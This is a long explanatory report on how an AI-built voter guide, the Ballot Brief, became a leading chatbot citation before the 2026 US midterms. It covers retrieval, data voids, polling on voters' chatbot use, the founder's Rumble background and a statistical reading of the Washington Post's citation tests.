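# How one man's AI-built voter guide became a leading source for chatbot answers about the 2026 US midterms

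## How chatbots find and cite sources when voters ask about elections

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about elections using both their training data and web pages they look up after receiving a question. Most of them link to some of those pages beside the answer. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the Washington Post found that one of the sites chatbots linked to most was the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one former technology executive runs and AI agents largely fill. Voter guides list the races and candidates on a voter's ballot, often with the candidates' positions. Such a small site can appear in so many answers in large part because of how chatbots search and because there is little information online about most American elections.

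### Training and retrieval

A language model, the program at the core of a chatbot, gets its general knowledge from training. Its developer runs a huge collection of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. Each web page changes those numbers only slightly. Training is close to useless for election facts because developers often release a model many months after they stop collecting text, and candidates file, withdraw and lose primaries in the meantime. A voter guide that went online in the summer of 2026 had little chance of getting into the training data of the chatbots that voters consulted that October.

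Retrieval is much faster. The chatbot searches the web, and its software gives the model text from a few pages along with the voter's question. The model then uses that text to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Because the model itself does not change, a page can affect answers as soon as a search index includes it, which takes days or sometimes hours. The page then affects answers for every voter who asks something similar, until it drops out of the search results.

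### One question about a House race

A voter might enter a ZIP code and ask who is running for the House there and what each candidate would do about rents.

The chatbot may answer from its training without searching, in which case it could well name the 2024 candidates. If it does search, it turns the question into several short queries: one to match the ZIP code to a congressional district, one for the candidates in that district, and perhaps one for each candidate's name with the word "housing". The voter seldom sees these queries, but a page that matches none of them can't become a source for the answer.

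The queries go to an index, a stored catalogue of pages that a search company's crawler has already visited. The index returns a ranked list of results for each query, usually as titles, addresses and short extracts. The software opens a few of the results, which may number in the dozens, and copies passages from them into the model's input. The model writes its answer from those passages, its training and what the voter has said so far. To add links, some systems have the model mark its sources as it writes, while others match sentences to pages afterwards.

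Outsiders know least about how chatbots choose their sources. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University noted that AI companies do not disclose how this choice is made, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the answers. Researchers therefore audit chatbots from the outside by asking them a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers or the sources.

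A small site has its best chance of being cited when the query is narrow. A newspaper may run forty stories about a House race without publishing a single page that lists every candidate's position on rents. A site that publishes that page, with a title close to the wording of the query, can be a better match than the newspaper, regardless of staff or reputation. Chatbots may also be unable to access the newspaper, because several major news organizations block AI companies' crawlers while they fight over payment and copyright. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an issue of Anchor Change's newsletter on technology and elections, argues that this creates a growing opportunity for anyone who can flood the web with material made for retrieval.

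Layout seems to help too, or at least campaigns believe it does. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that campaign strategists have begun to publish more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. This is called generative engine optimization, which means writing and arranging web pages so that chatbots find, use and cite them. It is the successor to search engine optimization and is not inherently dishonest, since a county clerk who moves the registration deadline into a plain sentence at the top of the page is also doing it.

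### What a link proves

Much of the evidence about chatbots and election websites consists of counts of citations, the links a chatbot attaches to its answer to show pages it used or recommends. Citations are easy to count, but the counts are weaker evidence of influence than they seem.

Chatbot answers contain many links. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products and found 1,571,181 citations in them, slightly more than ten per answer. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the election-integrity nonprofit States United, found an average of 10.2 links per answer for ChatGPT. These counts affect how to interpret citation share, the percentage of a chatbot's answers in a given test that cite a given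 website. If each answer has ten links, a site that is cited once in 20% of answers supplies only 2% of the links. The site may have supplied one sentence of each answer that cites it, or none of the text.

States United also found that in early February 2026, partway through the data collection, Google's AI search began responding to many election questions with only a list of links under a stock nine-word line. These lists averaged 9.6 links, compared with 3.7 in the earlier written summaries. Citation counts include every site on these lists, even though none of them shaped the text shown to the voter.

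When a chatbot answers a question, the page it links to may not support the answer. A model can state something from its training data, or from one page, and link to a different page. In a study the New York Times commissioned in early 2026, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) cited sources that did not support their claims 37% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. States United cites the study as a warning. The study used general questions, so the rate for election questions could be higher or lower.

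A web page can also influence a chatbot's answer without being linked. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that by May 2025 some of them had stopped citing a network of pro-Kremlin websites but still repeated Russian disinformation, now with links to other propaganda outlets. To show that a particular page shaped an answer, a researcher needs stronger evidence than a link. The best candidate is an odd mistake that appears only on that page and then turns up in the chatbot's reply.

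Accuracy audits separately test whether the answer is right by checking it against official records. Voters could do some of that checking themselves by opening the links, but Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found in data from March 2025 that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than users who saw none.

### Why local ballots are hard

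American ballots are long, and neighbors may receive different ones. Besides seats in Congress and governorships, the 2026 elections filled about 6,000 state legislative seats and many thousands of county, city, school board and judicial offices. The New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests and sent Claude a picture of the ballot. Another Californian turned to Claude because 61 candidates were running for governor. Several voters told NPR they used chatbots for contests far down the ballot, few of which get steady news coverage, so chatbots have fewer sources to draw on.

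A chatbot also has to work out which ballot the voter will get. House district lines cut through counties and ZIP codes, so the ZIP code in the example above may not be enough to identify the district. Several states, including Texas and California, redrew their House maps for 2026, and pages from 2024 still describe the old lines. The chatbot could identify the district with a street address and an official lookup tool, but it often has neither. When asked where to vote, the products that States United tested mostly referred voters to other sources. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places, compared with 33.6% of its other answers. A photograph of the ballot removes the need to identify the district, but the chatbot still has to find information about the candidates elsewhere.

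Chatbots often fail to name all the candidates in a race. When States United asked about the governor's races in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania in January and February 2026, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. Arizona had the worst results. It had at least nine declared candidates, with more still filing, and every written answer about its governor's race from ChatGPT or Google was incomplete. The answers almost never linked to the state's election site, where a voter could have found the full list. They relied on Wikipedia instead, and ChatGPT linked to it an average of 5.6 times per answer about a governor's race. Governor's races are among the best documented on any midterm ballot, while races for county commissioner seldom have a Wikipedia article for chatbots to cite.

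Researchers call such a gap a data void, meaning a question that few good web pages answer, so a weak page can become the main source. Sadeghi takes the term from Microsoft researchers, who applied it to topics where the available information "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One bad page has little effect on a chatbot's summary of an event if twenty sound pages also cover it. When only three pages cover it and two copied the third, the answer can be no better than that third page. Sadeghi's cases are about foreign propaganda, and ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, has shown how hostile actors can steer chatbots by targeting data voids. But ISD also points out that election procedures differ by state and often by county, and can change between elections, which is enough to produce thousands of voids without anyone intending it.

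A chatbot can leave gaps in its answer when it finds little information about a candidate. When a West Virginia voter discussed the state's Senate race with ChatGPT, in a conversation reported by NPR, it responded that less detailed material on immigration was available for the Democrat, Rachel Fetty Anderson, than for the incumbent, so it had not assigned her generic party positions. That was a good answer, though unsatisfying for the voter. Such gaps also favor some candidates over others. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably benefit candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

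Many local voids used to stay open because filling them cost too much. Somebody had to look up every candidate in every race for pages that a few hundred people might read. AI has removed most of that cost. On an AI-built site, AI gathers and writes most of the text and data, and people check little of it. Such a site can publish a page for every House district in the country within days. Each page may be the closest match on the web to some narrow question, and quite possibly no person has read it before a chatbot retrieves it.

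### How many Americans ask

Published estimates of the share of Americans who ask chatbots about elections range from 8% to around 40%, mostly because pollsters surveyed different groups and asked different questions.

The most direct measurement is from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,273 adults on October 12–18, 2026. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for that purpose, which is still some 20 million people. A local news site's account of the detailed results, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), puts the share among chatbot users at 15%. Of those who did ask about the election, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom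 to vote for, and the same share asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. (These breakdowns rest on 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.)

An older Pew figure, 42%, also appears in stories about voters and AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reported it from a February 2026 survey. NPR described it as the share of chatbot users who search for information with chatbots, but Pew's tables show that it is a share of all adults: 49% of adults use chatbots, and 86% of those users search for information with them, which comes to 42% of adults. The question did not mention elections, so searches on any topic counted, including recipes. The same survey found that 13% of adults get news from chatbots, which is a more useful comparison with the 8%.

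Other polls came closer to the election, and each asked a different question. The Rainey Center, a policy organization, polled voters for the issue of Anchor Change mentioned above. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters by the firm Change Research, and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers adults in general. AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked adults about past and planned use in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October.

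| Poll | Who and when | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green (Pew) | Adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Anchor Change (Rainey Center) | Voters, May 2026 | Ever having used AI tools to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% |
| Caucus AI (Change Research) | Registered voters, May 2026 | Being very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
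| AP-NORC, October poll | Adults, published October 2026 | Having used, or planning to use, AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Verasight | Adults, published April 2026 | Using chatbots at all to inform oneself about politics | about 44% |

Part of the gap arises because AP-NORC's 21% includes people who planned to use AI but had not yet done so, and some of them presumably never did. AP-NORC also asked about AI, which can include the summaries on a search page, whereas Pew asked about chatbots. The difference in populations should have the opposite effect. Voters are older than adults as a whole, and Pew found election use at 11% among adults under 50 but 4% among those 50 and over, so a poll of voters should show lower use than a poll of all adults.

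In Verasight's poll, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The remaining 44% includes people who did so only once, perhaps to ask what a tariff is, and politics is a far wider subject than one election. The National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit, reported 2 in 5, which is close to Verasight's figure and far from Pew's. Wording cannot explain all the differences, because the Rainey Center also asked about any use ever for politics and got 9%. People who would choose "rarely" on a scale may answer no to a yes-or-no question, but that seems unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, and differences in how the pollsters found their respondents probably matter too. Pew's 8% is the best estimate available of deliberate chatbot use in the last weeks before the vote, with AP-NORC's 21% as a generous upper figure.

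Neither number counts people who see AI answers while using an ordinary search engine. In the poll for Caucus AI, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share that expected to use a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) puts the share who come across them at least sometimes at 77%. In a summer poll, 15% of people named AI search results as a daily source of information about the government, up from 7% in 2024, while chatbots rose from 6% to 11%, according to a press release from AP-NORC (2026). Nobody outside Google knows how many searches about candidates produce a summary, since the company was switching summaries on and off for election questions as late as February.

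## The Ballot Brief and the man who built it

Ben Torres Ezrick, who runs the Ballot Brief, is a marketing executive. The fullest public account of his career is a June 12, 2025 announcement by Rumble, a video platform popular with American conservatives, that he would be its first chief marketing officer. His earlier employers included the advertising agency Ogilvy, the consultancy MediaLink and AT&T, where he launched marketing for ad sales. At Google, he ran consumer marketing for the navigation app Waze, and brand and growth for Google Maps. He then became head of brand at Zoom, where he introduced the company's AI assistant and led efforts to present Zoom as more than a tool for video meetings.

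In one of his jobs at Google, he led marketing for user-generated content across Search and Maps, such as the reviews and photos that the public adds to listings. Google needs a decent page for every café and hardware store in the country but cannot pay people to write them all. That job looks relevant in hindsight because a national voter guide has a similar problem with candidates.

Torres Ezrick had left Rumble by October 2026, when the Washington Post described him as a former executive there. None of the coverage gives his departure date, so it is unclear whether he still worked there when he began building the site.

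### How he built it

Torres Ezrick told the Post that he was frustrated with hunting for information about candidates and wanted to give voters a single place to find it. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in the Post's *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that the plan called for data on thousands of candidates. That is too much for one person to compile by hand, since 3,000 profiles at an hour each would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

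So he used AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. To profile a candidate, an agent might search for the name, open the campaign website and an official biography, copy out the facts, and search again if the voting record is missing. Torres Ezrick used teams of these agents to search the web and compile the dossiers on the site. The Post also looked at two similar new voter guides, and the founders of all three said they relied almost entirely on AI to gather and summarize their data. Duncan and Schaul do not report which models Torres Ezrick used, what instructions he gave them or how many profiles he read himself.

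He also wanted chatbots to read the site. According to his data, Microsoft's AI systems referred to the Ballot Brief more than 680,000 times over 30 days in September and October. The Post does not explain what counted as a reference, but the figure is believable because Microsoft's Copilot cited the Ballot Brief more often than any other site in the Post's own tests.

Nobody has reported whether Torres Ezrick did anything to attract chatbots beyond publishing the pages. He had spent years getting products noticed, so he probably knew something about generative engine optimization, but his pages filled data voids and may not have needed it.

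### What the site offers

An early version of The Ballot Brief was online by June 7, 2026. Its About page named no owner, but the site was very probably Torres Ezrick's, because it had the same name as his and similar features. The page described the site as a nonpartisan project to move voters from "who represents me?" to "what are they saying?" as quickly as possible.

Visitors could enter a ZIP code to see their candidates, or a full street address for a more precise result where the data allowed. Pages about each race linked to official election offices and to established reference sites such as Ballotpedia and Vote Smart. The site also offered a collection of candidate videos as source material for comparing the candidates. The page did not mention AI, so visitors would not have learned from it how the site got its information.

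The About page included a warning that election data is uneven, especially before filing deadlines and where ZIP codes cross district lines. The site relied on outside data services for local races. When those returned nothing precise, it showed federal and statewide information instead and directed the voter to official tools. In June, this meant it could do little for someone who wanted to know about a county commissioner.

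By October the site had candidate profiles with voting records, committee posts and positions on bills, at least for members of Congress. These profiles probably matter more to chatbots than the lookup tool does, because search companies' crawlers mostly collect pages that already have their own URLs. Each profile is such a page, while the lookup tool requires a voter to type an address into a form. Torres Ezrick still pointed to the lookup when he spoke to the Post. He said the site draws on official government sources and lets users enter an address for a more complete set of candidates, according to a companion story, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026).

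### The "right-wing" label

The label "right-wing" comes from a blog post published on November 2, the day before the election. Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology and democracy, linked to the Post's story under his own headline, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). He supports the label with one fact, that Torres Ezrick's most recent position was at Rumble. He calls Rumble a far-right service and writes that the connection "should probably give us some pause". A paragraph later he refers to a "potential rightward skew", so he treats as a possibility in the text what he states as fact in the headline. He cites no page on the Ballot Brief that favors Republicans, and he does not report asking Torres Ezrick about his politics.

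Most of the post is about a different worry, which is that one person controls a site that many chatbots read and that AI filled with little oversight. This worry doesn't depend on the person's politics. Isabel Linzer, an elections analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised it with Duncan and Schaul without mentioning party, saying that chatbots can easily come to rely on what "some random person publishes on an AI-generated website". Werdmuller probably overstates the audience, though, because he uses Pew's 42% figure for chatbot searches of any kind instead of its 8% figure for the election.

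"Right-wing activist" would be a stronger claim than "right-wing dude", since an activist works for a political cause. The career history in Rumble's announcement includes no job with a party, a campaign or an advocacy group. Torres Ezrick's closest thing to a political statement is in the same announcement, where he said, "You can't have free enterprise without free speech", and added that he was proud to join a company guided by the right to free expression. The remark would suit a conservative, since many American conservatives had by then made free speech their main complaint against the large platforms, but it would also suit any new marketing chief at Rumble, which markets itself on free speech.

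### What Rumble is and who uses it

How much the job reveals depends partly on what kind of company Rumble is. Its founder and chief executive, Chris Pavlovski, described it in nonpartisan terms in a *Written Statement* to a House subcommittee (Pavlovski, 2024). He said he founded Rumble in 2013 to give small creators an alternative, because the existing platforms had become beholden to large creators, brands and corporations. By January 2026 Rumble was calling itself a "Freedom-First technology platform", with businesses in cloud computing and AI as well as video.

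Fortune (2020) attributed Rumble's rapid growth that year mainly to conservatives frustrated with Twitter and Facebook for cracking down on hate speech and misinformation. Rumble's top videos included some from the conservative commentators Dan Bongino and Sean Hannity. In March 2021, Facebook removed an interview in which Donald Trump called the 2020 election a hoax. His daughter-in-law Lara Trump got around the ban by posting the interview to Rumble and sharing the link on Facebook. The Columbia Journalism Review recounts the episode in *Rumble Wants Your Attention* and calls this a popular tactic among election deniers.

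Friendly and hostile accounts largely agree about who appears on Rumble. In *Free Speech Thrives Online*, published by the conservative Daily Signal, Allen (2025) celebrates a daily lineup that includes Steven Crowder and Tim Pool, and gives an average of 68 million monthly users for late 2024. *The Mayor of the Manosphere*, in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, calls Rumble a clearing house for MAGA-affiliated personalities and conspiracy theorists. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group, found ads on the Rumble accounts of far-right figures, including a white nationalist, who had made antisemitic comments. Such findings are one basis for calling the whole platform far-right.

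Survey data give a better picture of Rumble's ordinary audience. According to the Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), 2% of US adults regularly get news on Rumble, including 5% of Republicans and Republican leaners and 1% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Of Rumble's users, 53% regularly get news there, which implies that around 4% of US adults use the site. Its news audience is therefore small and heavily Republican, but Pew did not ask whether it is far-right.

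It is fair to call Rumble's audience and best-known hosts right-leaning. Some of the people who post there are far-right, but that label poorly describes a company that also sells cloud services and advertising. Those businesses have political ties too. Schaul and Duncan identify Rumble as the platform that powers Truth Social, President Trump's social network. Torres Ezrick worked on the commercial side, where the company wanted him to find new audiences and customers. In the hiring announcement, he talked about connecting businesses and advertisers with Rumble's users.

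The job is still some evidence about his views, since someone with strong objections to Trump's movement would probably have turned it down. But it is weak evidence, because executives change employers for money, rank and interesting work, and nobody infers his politics from his years at Google and Zoom. The job is even weaker evidence about the text of several thousand profiles that AI agents wrote.

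### What he has answered

The Post's two stories do not settle whether the site is politically slanted. Both mention that Torres Ezrick worked at Rumble, and neither reports a slant in the site's pages. Duncan and Schaul found numerous factual mistakes, but the ones they describe, such as wrong committee posts and two candidates merged into one profile, look like careless data errors and do not obviously help either party. Still, the reporters were checking facts and sources, and the few errors they describe are too small a sample to rule out a slant.

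Torres Ezrick told the Post that he strives for accuracy, and he made several changes to how the site works after the reporters showed him their findings. He also said the aim was to give voters as much information as possible while "not being their sole resource". This is consistent with the June version of the site, which linked to official sources, but a voter who reads only a chatbot's summary may never see those links.

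Neither story quotes him on his politics or reports that anyone asked him about them. He does not appear to have replied publicly to Werdmuller's post or given a later interview, and there appears to have been no reporting on the Ballot Brief since the election.

### How to test for a slant

The site's claim to be nonpartisan rests on organizing its pages by office, district and candidate, and on making no endorsements. But a voter guide without endorsements can still favor one side, for instance by listing crime and immigration ahead of health care for every candidate, or by choosing a polished campaign video for one candidate and a hostile clip for the opponent.

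A researcher could detect this by comparing paired profiles. They would draw a random sample of races with one Republican and one Democrat, save both profiles, and remove names, parties and as many other giveaways as possible. Readers who did not know the study's purpose would then judge which profile in each pair made its candidate look better. If the site had no slant, and the candidates were otherwise comparable, the Republican profile should come out ahead about half the time. In 100 pairs, chance alone would usually put the number of Republican profiles rated better between 40 and 60, so a result of 75 would need another explanation.

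That explanation might be something other than a slant. Incumbents have voting records and committee posts, so their profiles are likely to be fuller than their challengers', and Republicans had more House seats to defend. Some candidates also publish far more detail about their positions than others. The researcher could deal with much of this by matching candidates on incumbency and running the same test on another guide, such as Ballotpedia. If the same Republicans did better on the Ballot Brief than on Ballotpedia, the difference would point to the Ballot Brief itself. The researcher could also check separately whether errors about one party's candidates tended to flatter them.

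Even a clear slant in the pages would not show that Torres Ezrick intended it. The agents could have picked it up from the websites they read or from the language model that wrote the summaries. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as his instructions to the agents or a pattern in his choice of profiles to edit by hand.

The test is cheap, and most of the material was on the public web before the election. Nobody appears to have published one.

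## How often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief in the Washington Post's test

The Washington Post measured how often chatbots linked to the Ballot Brief, but did not test the site for slant. Its reporters, Duncan and Schaul, worked with Promptwatch, a data firm that usually tells companies how often chatbots recommend their brands. Together they tested products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity.

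### What the Post asked

The Post asked every chatbot for a "voters guide for November 2026" covering every race and what the candidates say about the biggest issues. Each request ended with a home address, one for each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. The Post ran the test in September and again in October, after showing OpenAI the September results. According to the story, published in the last week of October, OpenAI saw those results "last week", so the October round probably finished only days before publication.

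Promptwatch's usual method suits this kind of test. *How Promptwatch collects data* (Necciai, 2025) explains that the firm's software opens a chatbot in a browser, types in the prompt as a person would, and copies the answer and its citations. Many competing tools use the chatbots' programming interfaces instead, which Necciai warns behave very differently from the products people use. If Promptwatch followed its usual method for the Post, the answers should be close to what a new visitor would have seen. A regular user might have seen different answers, since some chatbots draw on earlier conversations.

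### What the Post found

In September, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, more than any other site, but in October it did so in 4%. The Ballot Brief was also Copilot's most cited source, appearing in 75% of its answers. Claude at first relied on established voter guides run by nonprofits, then began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the October round.

Duncan and Schaul give no percentage for Claude, no October figure for Copilot, and no separate figures for the Google, Amazon and Perplexity products. Their results therefore can't be combined into a citation share for chatbots in general, and an average of 22% and 75% wouldn't describe any actual product. Chatbots often differ widely in the sources they use. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five AI models about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the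 election, and most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common.

In his blog post, Werdmuller quotes the 22%, the 75% and Claude's change, but leaves out ChatGPT's fall to 4%, the Post's latest figure. His readers on November 2 would have taken 22% as the current figure for ChatGPT.

The Ballot Brief's top ranking is also less impressive than it sounds, because the test put local sites at a disadvantage. A county clerk's website is useful for only one of the 3,100 addresses. A state election office's site can serve a whole state, but even Texas, which has the most counties, accounts for only 254 addresses, or about 8%. Even if ChatGPT had cited the correct state election office in every answer, no state's site would have come near 22%, so only a site covering the whole country could lead the table. The Ballot Brief still beat the other national sites, including Ballotpedia,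 though Ballotpedia was accidentally blocking ChatGPT for part of that time.

### Could chance explain ChatGPT's fall?

How often ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief depends on how many answers it gave, which is uncertain. Duncan and Schaul write that the chatbots were asked the question for an address in each county, which suggests about 3,100 answers per chatbot. But Schaul and Duncan describe an analysis of "more than 3,000" voter guides from six chatbots, which would be about 500 each. The conclusion is the same either way.

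The result can vary by chance, both because of which addresses were chosen and because the chatbot may cite different pages when asked the same question twice. The standard error is the usual estimate of this variation. For a share *p* measured in *n* answers, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 22% of 500 answers, that is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level, about 3.6 points. The table shows the ranges for both possible sample sizes.

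| Answers in each round | September share (22%) | October share (4%) | Size of the fall (18 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 18.4% to 25.6% | 2.3% to 5.7% | 14.0 to 22.0 points |
| About 3,100 | 20.5% to 23.5% | 3.3% to 4.7% | 16.4 to 19.6 points |

The September and October ranges are far apart in both rows. The fall is almost nine times its standard error with 500 answers per round, and almost 22 times with 3,100. Chance alone would produce a gap of even four standard errors less than once in 10,000 tries. The October round may have been smaller than the September one, but with 500 answers in September and only 100 in October, the gap would still be more than six standard errors, which is too large for chance to explain.

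The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and they were not entirely. ChatGPT probably found the same pages about a governor's race for many addresses in one state, so 60 answers from Texas carry less information than 60 from all over the country. But even if this overlap made 3,100 answers equivalent to only 400 independent ones, the fall would be almost eight standard errors. Chance would be a serious possibility only if each round had a few dozen answers.

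### What else changed between the rounds

Chance doesn't explain the fall, so something about ChatGPT or the web changed between September and October. The share fell right after OpenAI saw the results, and Schaul and Duncan report that the company appeared to change how ChatGPT handles requests for voter guides after the Post contacted it. That change probably explains much of the fall.

The effect depends on what OpenAI changed, though. If the company lowered the Ballot Brief's standing as a source, the change would affect every question about candidates. If ChatGPT instead began to decline more of these requests, or to answer them briefly and send people to official tools, almost every website's citation share would have fallen, and a voter who asked about a single candidate could still have received a link to the Ballot Brief.

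ChatGPT's renewed access to Ballotpedia is another possible cause. Ballotpedia, which has a staff of about 90, covers many of the same races. Its chief executive told Duncan and Schaul that faulty security settings had been blocking ChatGPT until the week before the story ran, the same week OpenAI saw the Post's results. If the block ended then, some citations would have moved to Ballotpedia even if OpenAI had done nothing. Torres Ezrick was also changing his site after the reporters showed him its mistakes, but those changes probably didn't drive chatbots away in general, because Claude was using the site more.

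Finally, chatbots' sources change even when nobody intervenes. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked the sources in AI search answers to questions about brands from January to March 2026. On average, 34% to 42% of the sources that appeared on either of two consecutive days appeared on both. For an answer with ten sources each day, about five or six would be the same.

Changes in citations also build up over longer periods. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) used 90 days of data to examine why chatbots cite some pages of a website more than others. Within a two-week period, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. ChatGPT's citation pattern shared 40% of its variation with the earlier pattern after two more weeks, but only 14% after ten weeks. Perplexity's shared none after ten weeks. The paper attributes this to chatbots writing new searches for every answer and to search results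 changing over weeks. A whole website's share of citations should be steadier, because when one of its pages drops out, another can take its place.

Election answers also changed that autumn. Over its full data collection, the study that Gardner describes found slightly more citations of social media (6%) than of campaign websites (4.6%). In October, however, chatbots cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined.

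Claude may be an example of this kind of drift. Anthropic did not explain why Claude's use of the Ballot Brief rose in October, and it is hard to see why the company would have wanted it to. If Claude's use could rise that much for no known reason, ChatGPT's could have fallen for an unknown reason too. But it would be a large coincidence for that to happen in the days just after OpenAI saw the results.

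The Post's data could help narrow down the cause. If OpenAI had acted against AI-built sites as a group, ChatGPT's citations of the two similar guides in the test should have fallen too. If Ballotpedia's return was the main cause, Ballotpedia should have gained roughly what the Ballot Brief lost. Daily measurements would help more, because a decision by OpenAI would probably cause a sudden drop, while drift would usually be slower. Promptwatch repeats its customers' prompts every day, so it could have collected this daily data.

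### What 680,000 references can include

Torres Ezrick's own figure of more than 680,000 references in 30 days, or about 22,700 a day, comes from actual use of Microsoft's products rather than from a test. Duncan and Schaul do not name the tool that produced it, but Microsoft offers two that could have.

The likelier one is Bing's dashboard for website owners. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* defines the dashboard's main figure as the total number of citations displayed as sources in AI-generated answers. The count covers Copilot, the AI summaries on Bing's results pages, and some products of Microsoft's partners. Someone who typed a candidate's name into Bing and scrolled past the summary could therefore add to the count without opening a chatbot. The figure also doesn't reflect where in the answer the link appeared.

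The other tool, Clarity, measures website traffic. According to Microsoft's *Understand Your Influence in AI Answers*, its count includes multiple citations within the same answer. That would matter a lot for a voter guide, since an answer about one address might link to separate profiles of the candidates for governor, Senate and House.

So 680,000 references could come from far fewer people. If the average answer cited two of the site's pages, and the average person saw three such answers, the total would represent about 113,000 people. Both averages are guesses, but the total needs some adjustment of this kind before anyone compares it with the number of voters.

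Neither description mentions removing automated questions, so the total may also include tests like the Post's, but they can't account for much of it. If Copilot answered 3,100 requests in a round and three-quarters of the answers cited the Ballot Brief five times each, that round would have added fewer than 12,000 citations, under 2% of the total. Most of the rest presumably came from ordinary users, though other companies and researchers also run automated tests.

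The count does not show what share of answers cited the site, because it leaves out the answers that didn't. It also doesn't show what people asked. Both dashboards list search phrases that led the AI to the site's pages, and Torres Ezrick could use them to work out how many citations came from requests for a full voter guide and how many from searches for a single name.

### One request and 3,100 equal counties

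The Post's request nearly described the Ballot Brief, which organizes its pages by race and lists candidates' positions. Chatbots cite other sources for other kinds of questions. In the study Gardner describes, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia supplied 18% of citations, but only 4% when the question repeated an attack on a Democratic candidate. Local news's share rose to 31% on those questions. When Miyazaki and Thompson asked one simple question about each Senate race, about a quarter of the citations from OpenAI's GPT were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites.

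The 22% and 75% citation shares therefore apply to requests for a complete voter guide. The Ballot Brief's share would probably be much lower for a question about when the polls close, but it might be just as high for one about a little-known House candidate's position on rent control. The Post's request was a reasonable choice because 76% of the people in Pew's October survey who asked chatbots about the election wanted candidates' positions. However, few voters ask about every race and every big issue at once.

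The Post also gave each county the same weight. Loving County, Texas, which has fewer than 100 residents, counted as much as Los Angeles County, which has almost 10 million. Roughly 150 counties hold about half of the country's people but make up only 5% of the test.

Counting every county equally, regardless of population, could skew the result considerably. Suppose ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 23% of its answers for the 2,950 smaller counties and in 3% for the 150 largest, which hold about half the population and where local newspapers and civic groups publish their own guides. The average across counties would be 22%, as in the Post's test, but the average across people would be 13%. The county average could instead be too low if ChatGPT cited the site more in big cities, whose ballots are often longer. The Post could settle this by weighting its existing results by population.

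### Whether the chatbots used the pages they cited

A chatbot can link to a page without having used it, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how often this happens in a standard model and in three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven pointed to a source the model had not used, and the extra training did not help.

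If the same rate applied to ChatGPT in September, it would have used the Ballot Brief in about 19% of its answers rather than 22%. The true rate could be quite different, since ChatGPT is a much larger system and the Post's request was much longer than a typical test question. A model's training data is also less likely to include the 2026 candidates than facts from Wikipedia, so the model has to get their names from a page it retrieves. But it may retrieve several pages that list the same candidates, and the links alone can't show which one it copied.

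A chatbot's sources can change without much effect on its answers. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated searches about two months apart and found that AI search systems retrieved quite different links, but their answers covered largely the same topics. ChatGPT's October answers may therefore have resembled its September answers more than the fall from 22% to 4% suggests. The clearest sign that a chatbot used the Ballot Brief's text is that the Post found one of the site's mistakes, about Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, in Copilot's answers.

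## How errors on AI-built pages reached chatbot answers

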